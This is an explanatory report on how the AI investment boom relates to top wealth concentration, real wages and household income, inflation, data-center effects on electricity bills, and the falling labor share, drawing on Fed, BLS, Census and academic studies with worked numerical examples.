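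Zwick also told Osmonbekov that owners and top workers of successful new companies suddenly move past other rich people. This turnover can make the top group's wealth grow even if its earlier members gain nothing. Suppose Ann has $100 million, Ben has $80 million, all in AI shares, and the "top group" is whichever of them is richer. If Ben's shares triple to $240 million, the top group's wealth rises 140%, although Ann is no richer. The Fed's figures include such gains.

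Interest rates affect asset prices because investors compare what an asset pays with what they could earn elsewhere. If a property pays $5 million a year forever and investors want a 5% return, they will pay $100 million for it. If they accept 4%, they will pay $125 million, even though the rent is the same. Low rates early in the pandemic therefore made owners of shares and houses richer for reasons unrelated to AI.

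More recently, high rates have widened the gap at the top by holding back other assets. According to Marketplace's *The stock market gap between AI and everything else is growing* (2026), shares of many non-technology companies struggled after Fed chairman Kevin Warsh signaled in August 2026 that rates would probably rise. When the S&P 500 set a record on October 6, only 24 of its stocks were at their highs for the year. Zwick also points to the effect of high rates on housing, which is a larger share of wealth for households just below the top 0.1% than for those in it.

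Corporate tax cuts can also raise share prices. If a government cuts the rate from 25% to 20%, a company with $100 million in profit keeps $80 million instead of $75 million, and its shares may rise by about 7%. Kiowa County Press' *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* attributes the gains to both the market and the president's policies, but reports that Emmanuel Saez, a Berkeley economist, sees the stock boom as the main reason for the recent rise in the top 1%'s share of wealth.

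### Would the wealth last?

Most of these gains are unrealized, so they depend on what investors will pay in the future. McKinsey's *Household wealth rises* estimates that only 20% of the growth in global household wealth in 2025 came from real capital formation, such as new buildings and machines. Rising share prices drove the growth in the United States.

Higher profits support at least some of the rise. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is eating the market and Wall Street strategists have bubble brain*, reports that technology shares cost about 25 times the profits analysts expected for the coming year, compared with 58 times at the internet boom's peak in 2000. But those expectations depend on AI spending continuing. Excluding companies in AI infrastructure and energy, analysts' forecasts of 2027 profits had hardly changed since the start of the year. AI companies also issued roughly half of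 new investment-grade bonds (bonds from borrowers with good credit ratings), so the spending depends on lenders as well as shareholders.

Some of the gains in the Fed's June figures may already have been lost. Sohn's *How the AI Giants Made the Stock Market Look Weaker* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell about 1% in October, while an equal investment in each of its companies would have gained about 5%. Falls in a few very large AI stocks caused the difference, which grew in early November. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT turns four, but is the AI boom running out of steam?* (2026) described a sell-off and a broader reassessment of the case for investing in AI.

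Before the internet crash, the average household in the top 0.1% had 6.5 times the wealth of the average household in the rest of the top 1%. The crash cut that ratio to about 5. The financial crisis cut it from 6.3 to about 5.5, judging by Fed figures that Pringle cites for the third quarter of 2010. The ratio is now 7.7, so neither crash reduced it permanently.

The poorer half did much worse in the financial crisis, because its wealth was mostly in mortgaged houses. In the same quarter of 2010 it had $330 billion, about 0.5% of household wealth, while the top 0.1% had $6.5 trillion, or nearly 11%. A fall in stock prices alone would affect the two groups quite differently.

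Suppose all stocks and funds that households own directly lost 30% of their value and nothing else changed. The top 0.1% would lose about $4.9 trillion, and its share of household wealth would fall from 15% to just under 14%, roughly where it was at the end of 2024. Its lead over the rest of the top 1% would shrink only slightly, from 7.7 times to about 7.5, because both groups have more than half their wealth in stocks. The lead would shrink more if the largest fortunes contain more AI shares than the average portfolio. The poorer half would lose about $200 billion, or 5% of its wealth, but its share would rise slightly, from 2.3% to 2.4%. These estimates leave out retirement accounts and any jobs lost in a recession that followed.

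## Has the middle class gained or lost during the boom?

Most American households own few shares, so their standard of living depends mainly on pay and prices. Average hourly pay bought about 2.5% more in October 2026 than in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. But it bought slightly less than in October 2025, because inflation jumped in the spring of 2026 while pay growth was slowing.

"Middle class" has no official definition. The usual stand-ins are the median wage and the median household income. Figures for both take months to appear, so the most recent evidence is average hourly pay, which can rise just because well-paid people get large raises.

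### Pay before and during the boom

Measured in October 2026 prices, average private-sector pay rose from about $37.09 an hour in November 2022 to $38.00 in October 2026, a gain of 91 cents in almost four years. These figures are converted from Bureau of Labor Statistics data in 1982 to 1984 prices, which put average pay at $10.99 an hour in November 2022 (YCharts, *US Real Average Hourly Earnings*) and $11.26 in October 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Real Earnings*, 2026).

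Starting from November 2022 makes the growth in real pay look larger, because inflation had just pushed real pay close to its low. Real pay was $11.20 in January 2022 and has risen only about 0.5% since then.

The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, breaks down hourly wages by level in *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled*, using the government's monthly household survey. Its yearly figures allow a comparison between the three years before the boom and the boom's first three years. In the table, a tenth of workers earn less than the 10th-percentile wage, and a tenth earn more than the 90th.

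| Wage level | Hourly wage in 2025 | Real change, 2019 to 2022 | Real change, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $14.56 | +8.3% | +6.2% |
| Median | $25.67 | +3.2% | +3.3% |
| 90th percentile | $64.52 | +4.7% | +2.6% |

The median wage rose about as much in the first three years of the boom as in the three years before. Low wages rose faster than high ones in both periods, so the wage gap between ordinary workers and well-paid professionals narrowed. At the same time, the richest households pulled further ahead in wealth. But the household survey can't measure the very highest pay. Using Social Security records, the Institute found that wages for the top 1% rose 182% between 1979 and 2023, about three times as much as wages at the 90th percentile.

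The Cleveland Fed's *Dollars and Cents* (2026) finds a similar pattern with a different method. Between early 2020 and the third quarter of 2025, real hourly pay rose 9.7% at the 10th percentile, 6.3% at the median and 4.5% at the 90th percentile. In dollars the order is reversed, with hourly gains of $1.34 at the 10th percentile, $1.75 at the median and $3.09 at the 90th percentile.

These estimates are probably a little high. The Cleveland Fed divides weekly pay by 40 hours, so a longer working week looks like a higher hourly wage. It also uses the same price index for everyone, although poorer households faced higher inflation than average from 2022 to 2024. Earlier Cleveland Fed research that allowed for this difference found that the purchasing power of the bottom 40% of workers grew by about 4.5% from 2019 to 2024.

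Much of the median worker's gain during the boom only made up for earlier losses. Real median pay peaked in early 2021, fell by more than $1 an hour as inflation rose sharply, and didn't return to its peak until the second quarter of 2025. It had grown faster before the pandemic, rising $2.41 between 2015 and 2020. At the end of the period the Cleveland Fed studied, median pay was still below where the earlier trend would have taken it.

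### Household income

Median household income was $87,460 in 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026). This was a record, 2.6% higher than in 2024 after inflation (Rugaber, *American incomes finally top pre-pandemic levels, fighting against inflation all the way*, 2026). But it was only 2.5% higher than in 2019, so median income had not grown between 2019 and 2024. It had risen 19% in the six years before 2019.

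Wages grew more than household income over the same years, probably in part because the population is aging and retired households have lower incomes. The Census measure of household income includes investment income and Social Security as well as wages, but not food aid, Medicaid or unrealized gains.

In 2025, income at the 90th percentile rose 1.7% to $261,300, while income at the 10th percentile slipped to just over $20,000. The ratio between them rose from 12.7 to a little over 13, still below its 2021 record of 13.5. Equitable Growth (2026) summarizes a separate official estimate that the real income of the poorest fifth of households grew 1.5% in 2025, compared with 2.1% for all households.

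By these measures, the middle did better than the bottom in 2025 and slightly better than the upper-middle. None of the measures covers 2026, when prices began to rise faster than pay.

### The missing inflation figure

Average hourly pay rose 3.1% in the year to October 2026, but there is no official figure for how much prices rose over the same period. A government shutdown kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting prices in October 2025, so it had nothing to compare the October 2026 prices with (Cameron 2026, *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*). For the same reason, it couldn't publish a yearly change in real pay.

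The neighboring months give a good estimate of yearly inflation in October 2026. The price index was 336.3 in September 2026, 3.7% higher than a year earlier, so it was about 324.3 in September 2025. By October 2026 it was 337.5, up 4.1% in thirteen months. If prices didn't change in October 2025, yearly inflation in October 2026 was 4.1%. If they rose 0.3% that month, it was just under 3.8%. Inflation was therefore about 4%, and real hourly pay fell by between 0.6% and 0.9%.

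In September, the last month with official figures for both pay and prices, real hourly pay was 0.5% lower than a year before. Real weekly pay was unchanged only because the average working week had become 0.6% longer.

### Why pay fell behind

The war with Iran seems to have been the main new cause of inflation in 2026. In February, real hourly pay was still 1.2% higher than a year earlier, but by May it was 0.8% lower, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Ben Zipperer wrote in June, in the Economic Policy Institute's *Macroeconomics* (2026) series, that the war's effect on energy prices had wiped out all the growth in real wages since January 2025. Inflation was then 4.2%, and he found that the excess inflation was limited to energy and airfares.

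By the autumn, inflation had spread beyond food and energy. Cameron reports that consumer prices rose 0.6% in September, driven by fuel, and another 0.4% in October. Excluding food and energy, they rose 0.3% in each month, a pace of roughly 3.7% a year. Expensive fuel may have raised the cost of other goods, or there may have been other causes.

Pay growth had been slowing too. Real hourly pay rose 0.8% in the year to September 2025 but fell 0.5% in the year to September 2026, a swing of 1.3 percentage points. Before adjusting for inflation, yearly pay growth slowed by about 0.7 points, from 3.9% in October 2025 to 3.2% in September 2026. So roughly half of the swing came from slower pay growth rather than higher inflation.

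Tariffs may have both raised prices and weakened hiring. They make imported goods more expensive, and they can discourage hiring by firms that depend on imports or can't predict their costs. The Economic Policy Institute blames tariffs, deportations and federal layoffs for the weak labor market of 2025, when employers added an average of 49,000 jobs a month, compared with 168,000 in 2024. It doesn't estimate how much each policy mattered. By its measure, inflation fell from 2.9% in 2024 to 2.5% in 2025, though it might have fallen further without tariffs.

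Housing costs affect households so differently that an average can mislead. The consumer price index treats homeowners as if they paid rent to themselves, and housing makes up about a third of the index. If rents rise 5%, measured real pay falls for everyone. A tenant really is worse off, but an owner with a fixed-rate mortgage pays the same as before. Someone trying to buy a first home also faces mortgage rates, which the index doesn't count directly.

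AI investment could raise living costs by competing with households for electricity, construction workers and borrowed money. If this extra demand adds to inflation, the Federal Reserve may keep interest rates higher, which would make mortgages more expensive. The Fed raised rates by a quarter of a percentage point in September 2026, but AI spending was not the only reason, since fuel prices were also rising fast. Detailed evidence of how AI's demand has affected household costs exists only for electricity.

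AI may also raise households' costs. *The Hidden Costs of AI for American Households* (Bharwani, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, argues that AI helps scammers impersonate people and helps companies charge each customer the most that customer will pay. Reported fraud losses did rise in 2025, but that total includes scams that would have happened without AI.

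### Is it an economy for billionaires?

Josh Bivens, chief economist of the Economic Policy Institute, connects the squeeze on pay to AI in the institute's *A hot economy for billionaires, but not for everyone else* (November 2026). He argues that the race to build AI is now the economy's only real source of strength. He says the spending benefits a narrow group and imposes costs on typical families, while doing little for the wider labor market.

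Slower pay growth supports his description of the past year. The evidence from hiring is less clear. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October, when analysts had expected 65,000, but a single month can be misleading.

Over a longer period, the lowest-paid workers did unusually well. Arindrajit Dube reports in *Inflation inequality meets wage compression* that real wages rose around 15% at the 10th percentile from 2019 to 2024, more than in the previous 40 years combined. Real wages rose around 6% at the median and 7% at the 90th percentile. In an earlier paper, Dube, David Autor and Annie McGrew documented this narrowing of the wage distribution, or wage compression, and traced it to the tight labor market after the pandemic, when employers short of staff had to compete for low-wage workers.

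Dube's *The Wage Compression that Persisted* finds that most of the narrowing in wage gaps remained in November 2025. But low-wage workers' real wages fell 0.3% in 2025 while the median real wage rose 0.8%, according to the Economic Policy Institute.

In a May 2026 article, Bivens himself noted that real wages rose from 2019 to 2024, when inflation averaged 4.2%, but fell from 2007 to 2012, when it averaged 1.8%. Wages did better in the later period because unemployment was much lower after the pandemic than after the financial crisis. His argument about a billionaires' economy therefore fits 2026 far better than the whole period since 2019.

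It also doesn't follow that AI investment made workers worse off. If it is the main thing keeping the economy going, they might have had fewer jobs and smaller raises without it. AI might also be holding down pay in the jobs it can do, but testing this requires comparing occupations rather than looking at national averages.

### Do the richest fifth do most of the spending?

Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, estimates that the highest-income fifth of households accounts for nearly 60% of US consumer spending. If he is right, total spending could keep growing while most families cut back, as long as that fifth spent enough.

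The estimate uses Federal Reserve data to work out how much each income group saves, then treats the rest of the group's after-tax income as spending. It doesn't use records of what people buy, so any error in saving causes an equal and opposite error in spending. Suppose the top fifth has $100 of after-tax income and everyone else spends $60. If the top fifth saves $30, it spends $70, or 54% of all spending. If it saves only $15, it spends $85, or 59%.

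The Consumer Expenditure Survey, in which the government asks households what they bought, puts the top fifth's share of spending much lower, at about 40%. That is probably too low, because the richest households are hard to recruit and surveys tend to miss some of their spending. But the top fifth receives only about half of household income by the Census Bureau's count, and saves a larger share of it than other households do. The top fifth could account for 60% of spending only if the Census Bureau missed a lot of their income, or if these households paid for much of their spending by selling assets or borrowing.

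The rich probably account for between 40% and 60% of total spending. Even 60% wouldn't show that the middle class was losing, since the rich's share can grow while everyone spends more.

### How electricity prices are set

Data centers often buy power from the same grids as households, which makes electricity the most direct link between AI and the cost of living. Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara (2026) review the research in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, written for Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. ("Load" means electricity demand.) They report that average residential prices roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025.

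A household's electricity bill covers power plants, long-distance transmission lines and the local network of poles and wires. A state commission decides how much the utility may collect for most of the network and, in some states, for the power plants too. It multiplies the depreciated value of the utility's equipment by an allowed rate of return and adds operating costs such as fuel and maintenance. It then divides the total among households, shops and factories.

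Because much of this cost is fixed, a new customer can make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Suppose a utility has to recover $1,000 and sells 10,000 kilowatt-hours, so the average price is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another 2,500 kilowatt-hours.

| Situation | Cost to recover | Kilowatt-hours sold | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1,000 | 10,000 | 10 cents |
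| Data center adds $100 of cost | $1,100 | 12,500 | 8.8 cents |
| Data center adds $400 of cost | $1,400 | 12,500 | 11.2 cents |

The average price falls if serving the data center costs less than 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and rises if it costs more. But households don't necessarily pay the average. If the data center adds $100 of cost and negotiates a price of 3 cents, it pays only $75. The other customers cover the remaining $1,025, so their price rises to 10.25 cents even though the average has fallen.

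In many regions, power plants compete in a wholesale market. Each plant offers electricity at roughly the cost of producing it, and the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. The most expensive offer it accepts sets the price for every plant. If demand grows and that offer rises from $40 to $60 per megawatt-hour, every plant running at that time gets $60.

Some regions also hold capacity auctions, which pay plant owners for promising to be available in a future year. PJM, which operates the grid for 67 million people in 13 states, including Virginia and Ohio, runs the largest. Its price rose from $29 per megawatt per day for 2024 to $329 for 2026 and a record $334 for 2027. Each kilowatt of peak demand therefore cost about $11 a year at the 2024 price and $120 at the 2026 price. A household that accounts for 2 kilowatts would pay about $18 a month more if that whole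 increase reached its bill.

### Have data centers raised household bills?

From 2019 to 2024, the states where electricity demand grew fastest generally had smaller price increases, and in some of them real prices fell. Most of this evidence comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the US Department of Energy funds. In those years, utilities were mostly replacing old equipment, which they would have had to do anyway, so extra sales spread the cost over more electricity.

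Other causes explain many of the largest increases. Wildfire costs add about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour to California prices, which averaged over 27 cents across all customers in 2025. A typical Central Maine Power customer pays about $20 a month for recovery from the 2024 winter storms. Natural gas supplies 43% of American electricity, so gas prices also affect bills.

Data centers were also a smaller part of demand then. They used 1.9% of the country's electricity in 2018 and 4.4% in 2023, and forecasts for 2028 range from 6.7% to 12%. Many grids had spare capacity in the earlier period, so the results may not hold once utilities have to build new plants and lines, especially since equipment now costs more. In Virginia and Texas, two hubs of data center construction, real electricity prices fell before 2025 and rose that year.

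PJM offers the clearest evidence that data centers have raised costs. In the auction that set the record price for 2027, the capacity on offer fell 6.6 gigawatts short of the reserve PJM wanted. Forecast demand had grown by 5.2 gigawatts, almost entirely because of data centers. Without a temporary cap, the price would have been nearly $530 instead of $334.

High capacity prices are supposed to encourage companies to build power plants, but plants take years to build. Until new ones open, much of the extra money goes to the owners of existing plants. PJM also bases its auctions on forecasts, so households may pay for data centers that never get built.

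Location also matters within regions. The Columbia review cites data in which wholesale electricity prices near data centers were up to 20% higher than in areas more than 150 miles away. The data centers may not have caused the whole difference, since developers may favor places where demand was already growing. But a statewide average could completely hide a local effect like this.

The most favorable results come from a study by the consultancy E3 for Amazon, one of the largest owners of data centers. It found that data centers in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi paid their utilities at least what it cost to serve them, with a surplus of about $3.4 million in 2025 for a typical 100-megawatt site. Shared among a million customers, that would be $3.40 each for the year. The method is reasonable, but the result depends on what the utility charges, and the four places may not represent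 the country.

Research on who pays for new transmission lines points the other way. One analysis in the review found that utilities charged customers in seven PJM states $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects that connected data centers. Utilities can classify these projects as improvements to the whole grid, and regulators then spread the cost over all customers. Since utilities earn a return on what they build, they have little reason to object. Some also sign confidential contracts with data centers, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether households are subsidizing the data centers.

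Residential electricity prices rose 27% from 2019 to 2024, while commercial and industrial prices rose 19%. This may be because households are subsidizing large customers, but it could also be because much of the new spending went on local poles and wires, which households use more than large factories do.

Nobody knows how much capacity data centers will need. Forecasts of additions to the grid by 2030 range from 50 gigawatts to more than 125. EPRI, a research institute funded mostly by power companies, produced one of them with the research group Epoch AI. Utilities are building equipment meant to last 40 or 50 years, and if AI needs less power than they expect, their remaining customers may have to pay for that equipment.

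Google, which builds data centers, supported the Columbia review through its charitable arm, Google.org, but the review covers at length findings that the industry would dislike. It concludes that rising demand doesn't explain most past price increases, but could raise household bills from now on unless regulators make data centers pay for the equipment they need. Oregon already requires utilities to charge data centers separate rates. Harder (2026), in *Who pays for the AI power boom?*, reports that such decisions could affect bills for years.

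The added cost is still modest for a typical household. If data centers raise the price of electricity by 10%, a household that spends $150 a month on it would pay $180 more a year. That is 0.2% of the median household income, but 0.9% of a $20,000 income. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* describes a study that found a disproportionate burden on poorer rural households. Even in 2024, before prices rose sharply, about 24% of households were unable to pay an electricity bill in full.

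Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, rejects the idea that the boom serves only oligarchs. Households get consumer surplus from free and cheap AI tools, and price indexes mostly don't capture this surplus.

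## Is AI already moving income from workers to owners?

In the third quarter of 2026, American employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total that people and companies earn from production before subtracting wear on equipment. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees get less than half. The record low comes during the AI boom, but employees' share had been falling for decades before it.

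### How automation divides income

Economists often analyze automation with a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who set out a short version in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). In their model, production is a set of tasks rather than jobs. At an insurance company, the tasks might include answering calls, checking documents and inspecting damaged cars. The company gives each task to people or to machines, whichever costs less.

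When a machine becomes cheaper than people at a task, the company gives the task to the machine, and the people who did it have to look for work in the tasks that remain. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. It lowers the labor share and pushes wages down. But the company's costs also fall, so its customers can buy more from it or from other companies, which increases demand for the tasks people still do. This productivity effect pushes wages up. Over longer periods, companies also create new tasks that people do better than machines, such as programming when computers arrived. This reinstatement effect raises both wages and the labor share.

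Suppose an economy has ten tasks and always spends a tenth of its income on each. People do six tasks and machines do four, so the labor share is 60%. If output is $100 per worker, the average wage is $60. Then someone invents a machine that does one of the people's tasks at half the labor cost. People now do five tasks, and the labor share falls to 50%.

Output would have to rise to $120 to keep the wage at $60. Halving the cost of a tenth of all work saves only about 5%, so at first output rises to about $105 and the wage falls to $52.50. The existing machines now do five tasks instead of four, and each earns its owner about 31% more than before, which gives investors a reason to build more. If they keep building until a machine earns only what it did at the start, the number of machines grows by about 70%, output reaches $138 and the wage reaches $69.

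| Stage | Tasks people do | Labor share | Output per worker | Average wage | Left for machine owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 6 of 10 | 60% | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Just after automation | 5 of 10 | 50% | $105 | $52.50 | $52.50 |
| After investors add machines | 5 of 10 | 50% | $138 | $69 | $69 |
| A new human task replaces a machine task, with output unchanged | 6 of 10 | 60% | $138 | $83 | $55 |

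Workers in this example lose at first and gain later, while the labor share stays at 50%. Their eventual gain depends on how much cheaper the machine is than people. If it had been only 5% cheaper, the wage would have ended up just under $61, even after all the extra investment. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it displaces many people but saves little.

The example also assumes that people still have tasks to move to, which would not be true under full automation, and that spending on each task stays at a tenth of income. If people spend less on a task once machines make it cheap, the labor share falls less, or may even rise.

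*Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that the falling labor share accounted for about 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, because the automation behind it raised output so much. It also estimates that a 1% fall in the labor share raises wages by about 2.4%. Both results depend on the unit used to measure capital, because the formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour of work. Measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars could reverse the sign.

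The paper also assumes competitive markets. If companies use market power to raise their profits, the labor share and wages both fall, with no gain in output to compensate. So it matters why the American labor share has fallen.

### What the record shows

Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) compares employees' share of gross domestic income in 1980 and late 2025. The newest profit figure, from EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026), is a share of gross domestic product, which in theory equals gross domestic income.

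| Share of US income | 1980 | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' wages and benefits | 58% | 51.4% | 49.6% |
| Corporate profits | 7.2% | 11.7% | 13.4% |

Employees' share of income fell by 6.6 percentage points in the 45 years to 2025 and by another 1.8 points in the following year, when the share going to corporate profits rose by almost exactly the same amount. In an economy of about $33 trillion, 1.8 points is roughly $600 billion a year, or about $3,600 for each employed person.

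The true fall over the past year was probably somewhat smaller. National income grew by about 6%, so the two percentages imply that total employee pay grew by 2.3%. But average hourly pay alone rose by more than 3%, and employers were adding jobs. The government revises these accounts regularly and may since have lowered its figure for 2025.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has its own measure, which covers nonfarm businesses and counts part of self-employed people's income as pay. By that measure, the labor share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It had been 53.7% one quarter earlier and 63.9% at the start of 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*).

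Most of that decline came well before ChatGPT. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November 2026 that the share had stayed between 60% and 65% from the end of the Second World War until it began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). A chart in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. The current figure is therefore one or two points below its recent range, but about eleven points below its level in 2000.

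### How much of the long decline is real?

Part of the long decline in the labor share may come from a change in accounting. Suppose a company sells $1,000 of goods and pays its workers $600, including $100 to those who write its software. Under the old rules, the software was an ordinary expense, output was $1,000, and the labor share was 60%. National accountants now count the software as an investment the company has produced for itself, which raises output to $1,100. Pay is still $600, so the labor share falls below 55%, even though the company and its workers receive the same amount of money as before.

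Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng argued in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (2020) that this treatment of software, research and similar spending explains the entire long decline in the labor share. Their conclusion depends on crediting all the added income to capital, as the official accounts do. Some of that income might belong to workers, such as founders and engineers who accept shares in place of salary. Because AI labs spend so much on research and software, the same accounting rule may be lowering the measured labor share now.

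Matthew Rognlie's *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015) found that, after subtracting depreciation, housing accounted for most of the long rise in capital's share of income in rich countries. If that is right, much of the income that workers seemed to lose to company owners went to landlords and homeowners, including the rent that statisticians count homeowners as paying themselves.

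Neither argument explains much of the past year's change. The software rule has applied throughout. Research spending has grown, but it would have to grow extraordinarily fast to move the national share by almost two points. Housing can't be the main reason, because the matching gain was in corporate profits.

### Where did the extra profits come from?

Until early 2026, the data on profits seemed to contradict the idea that AI was shifting income to owners. Josh Bivens made this case in notes for *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, published by the Economic Policy Institute (EPI). Profits at corporations outside finance rose by about 5 percentage points as a share of their income between the end of 2019 and the end of 2023. Workers then regained 2 of those points in 2024 and 2025, while companies were supposedly adopting AI faster. Bivens attributed the earlier rise to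 strained supply chains and temporary power over prices after the pandemic. His summary of the notes, EPI's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, dates the decline in profits from 2022 instead.

Profits have since risen sharply. Corporate profits grew by $384 billion at an annual rate in the second quarter of 2026 and by $206 billion in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash*, reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that nonfinancial companies' profits had reached 15.2% of the value they added, close to the highest since the Second World War. So Bivens's finding holds for 2024 and 2025 but not for the present.

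The new profits don't look much like the result of machines replacing people. Michael Gapen, an economist at Morgan Stanley, found that companies outside finance raised their prices by 2.3 cents per unit of output in the second quarter while their costs barely changed. He doubted that they could keep this up. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, credits productivity growth mainly to older kinds of automation, tighter cost control and ordinary investment (Roytburg 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). Michael Feroli of JPMorgan found that returns on capital rose to a higher level around the pandemic, which also suggests a cause that predates the AI boom.

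Companies that merely use AI showed little benefit from it early in the year. Fortune (2026) reported that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, said in February that he saw no sign of AI in the profit margins of S&P 500 companies outside the "Magnificent Seven".

However, Morgan Stanley expects AI-related stocks, including companies that sell AI equipment and computing power, to account for nearly 40% of the growth in S&P 500 earnings in 2026 and 2027. Part of this growth comes from when companies record costs. Suppose a cloud company pays $100 for chips that cost $30 to make and will last five years. The chip company records a $70 profit immediately, but the cloud company deducts only $20 a year. Their combined profit rises by $50 in the first year, even if nobody has paid to use the chips yet. In each of the next four years, it is $20 lower than it would have been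 without the purchase, unless customers pay enough for AI to cover that cost.

AI is therefore probably moving some income to owners already, mainly because companies are spending so much on it. This shift could reverse if the spending slows. Daco points out that a few technology companies also gained first in the 1990s, but cheaper software then raised productivity across the economy, and wages then rose. He doesn't think AI will necessarily follow the same path, and he sees nothing that would stop the labor share from falling below 50%.

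### Has pay fallen in the jobs that use AI most?

To isolate AI's effect on pay, researchers compare occupations. Edlich and Slok compared 321 of them from 2015 to 2025 in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (July 2026). They measured each occupation's exposure to AI with a score from Anthropic, based on usage records for its AI model Claude. The score is the percentage of the occupation's tasks, weighted by importance, that people were doing with Claude. Only 11 occupations scored at least 50%, the cutoff for high exposure. Those 11 employ 5.8 million people, nearly half of them customer service representatives.

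Edlich and Slok used difference-in-differences. If average pay in exposed occupations rose from $50,000 to $51,000 while pay in other occupations rose from $50,000 to $54,000, the estimated effect would be a loss of $3,000. The method assumes that pay in both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI.

Edlich and Slok found that from 2023 on, real pay in the exposed occupations was 6.7% lower than the comparison with other occupations would predict. This is the average gap over three years, not a new loss each year. The gap was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and not statistically significant in the highest-paid quarter. Employment didn't change significantly, so they concluded that employers were keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay rather than by cutting jobs.

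The result depends heavily on the exposure cutoff. With a cutoff of 40%, the loss is only 1.9%. With a cutoff of 60%, it is 1.7% and could easily be due to chance. Edlich and Slok call the finding robust because all three estimates are negative. But if AI were lowering pay, we would expect the most exposed occupations to lose the most. Instead, much of the 6.7% loss must come from the four occupations that scored between 50% and 60%: statistical assistants, software testers, financial analysts and database architects.

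Pay in the occupations most exposed to AI doesn't suggest a general squeeze either. Between 2022 and 2024, real pay fell 6.1% for computer programmers, but it rose between 2 and 3.2% for the other four occupations with the highest exposure scores: customer service representatives, data entry keyers, medical records specialists and market research analysts. The average rise across all 321 occupations was 0.4%.

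The estimates for smaller groups are even less reliable. Edlich and Slok report a 24.3% loss in service occupations but warn that this estimate rests on little data. Only one of the 11 exposed occupations, medical transcriptionists, seems to be a service occupation, and it employs about 0.03% of American workers. Speech recognition had also been taking over transcription for years before ChatGPT.

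The jump in low wages after the pandemic is another problem for the comparison. Even without AI, pay would have grown more slowly in office jobs, where AI exposure is highest, than in restaurant and warehouse jobs.

An occupation's exposure score is also a poor guide to how much its workers use AI. Lichtenberg describes a survey of nearly 14,000 workers by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin, David Deming and Tyler Schumacher, in which exposure scores explained only about half of the differences in use. A standard score predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 16.8% did, because privacy rules and the consequences of errors made them cautious. Inaccurate scores usually make a real effect harder to detect, so a weak result doesn't prove that AI has had no effect.

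Edlich and Slok estimate the total loss of pay at $28 billion a year. Even if that is right, it is less than 0.1% of national income, while employees' share fell by 1.8 percentage points in the past year alone. Lower pay in exposed jobs can therefore explain only a very small part of that fall.

### Are young workers losing out?

Employers can save on labor by not hiring beginners, which would barely change total employment in an occupation at first. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked at young workers separately, using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. They compared workers within the same company so that a bad year for one employer would not look like an effect of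 AI. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, and the declines were largest where people used AI to replace work rather than to assist with it.

They found the effect mainly in employment, with little change in pay, while Edlich and Slok found the reverse. Both could be right, because they looked at different groups. If a company with nine experienced workers on $80,000 and three beginners on $50,000 stops employing beginners, its average pay rises from $72,500 to $80,000, although nobody has had a raise. Average pay can therefore hide a loss of entry-level jobs.

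Researchers at IESE Business School found signs of both effects in data on 138 million workers, according to Lichtenberg. At companies exposed to AI, starting pay fell most for junior jobs, fell less for mid-level jobs, and stayed level or rose for senior ones. These companies also hired fewer juniors relative to mid-level staff.

Other explanations are possible. Technology companies, which employ many young people in exposed occupations, hired heavily in 2021 and 2022 and then cut back as interest rates rose. Comparing workers within the same company helps, but a company that overhired may cut its junior programmers first whether or not it uses AI. Bivens also notes that when unemployment rose among young graduates in 2024, it rose for everyone else too.

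Several other studies found little or no effect. Anthropic's study of March 2026 found only a small and statistically insignificant difference in unemployment between exposed and unexposed workers, according to an industry guide by Digital Applied (2026). Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's 2025 paper *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark to official records of their pay and hours. It found no change in either and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time, but very little of that saving turned into higher pay.

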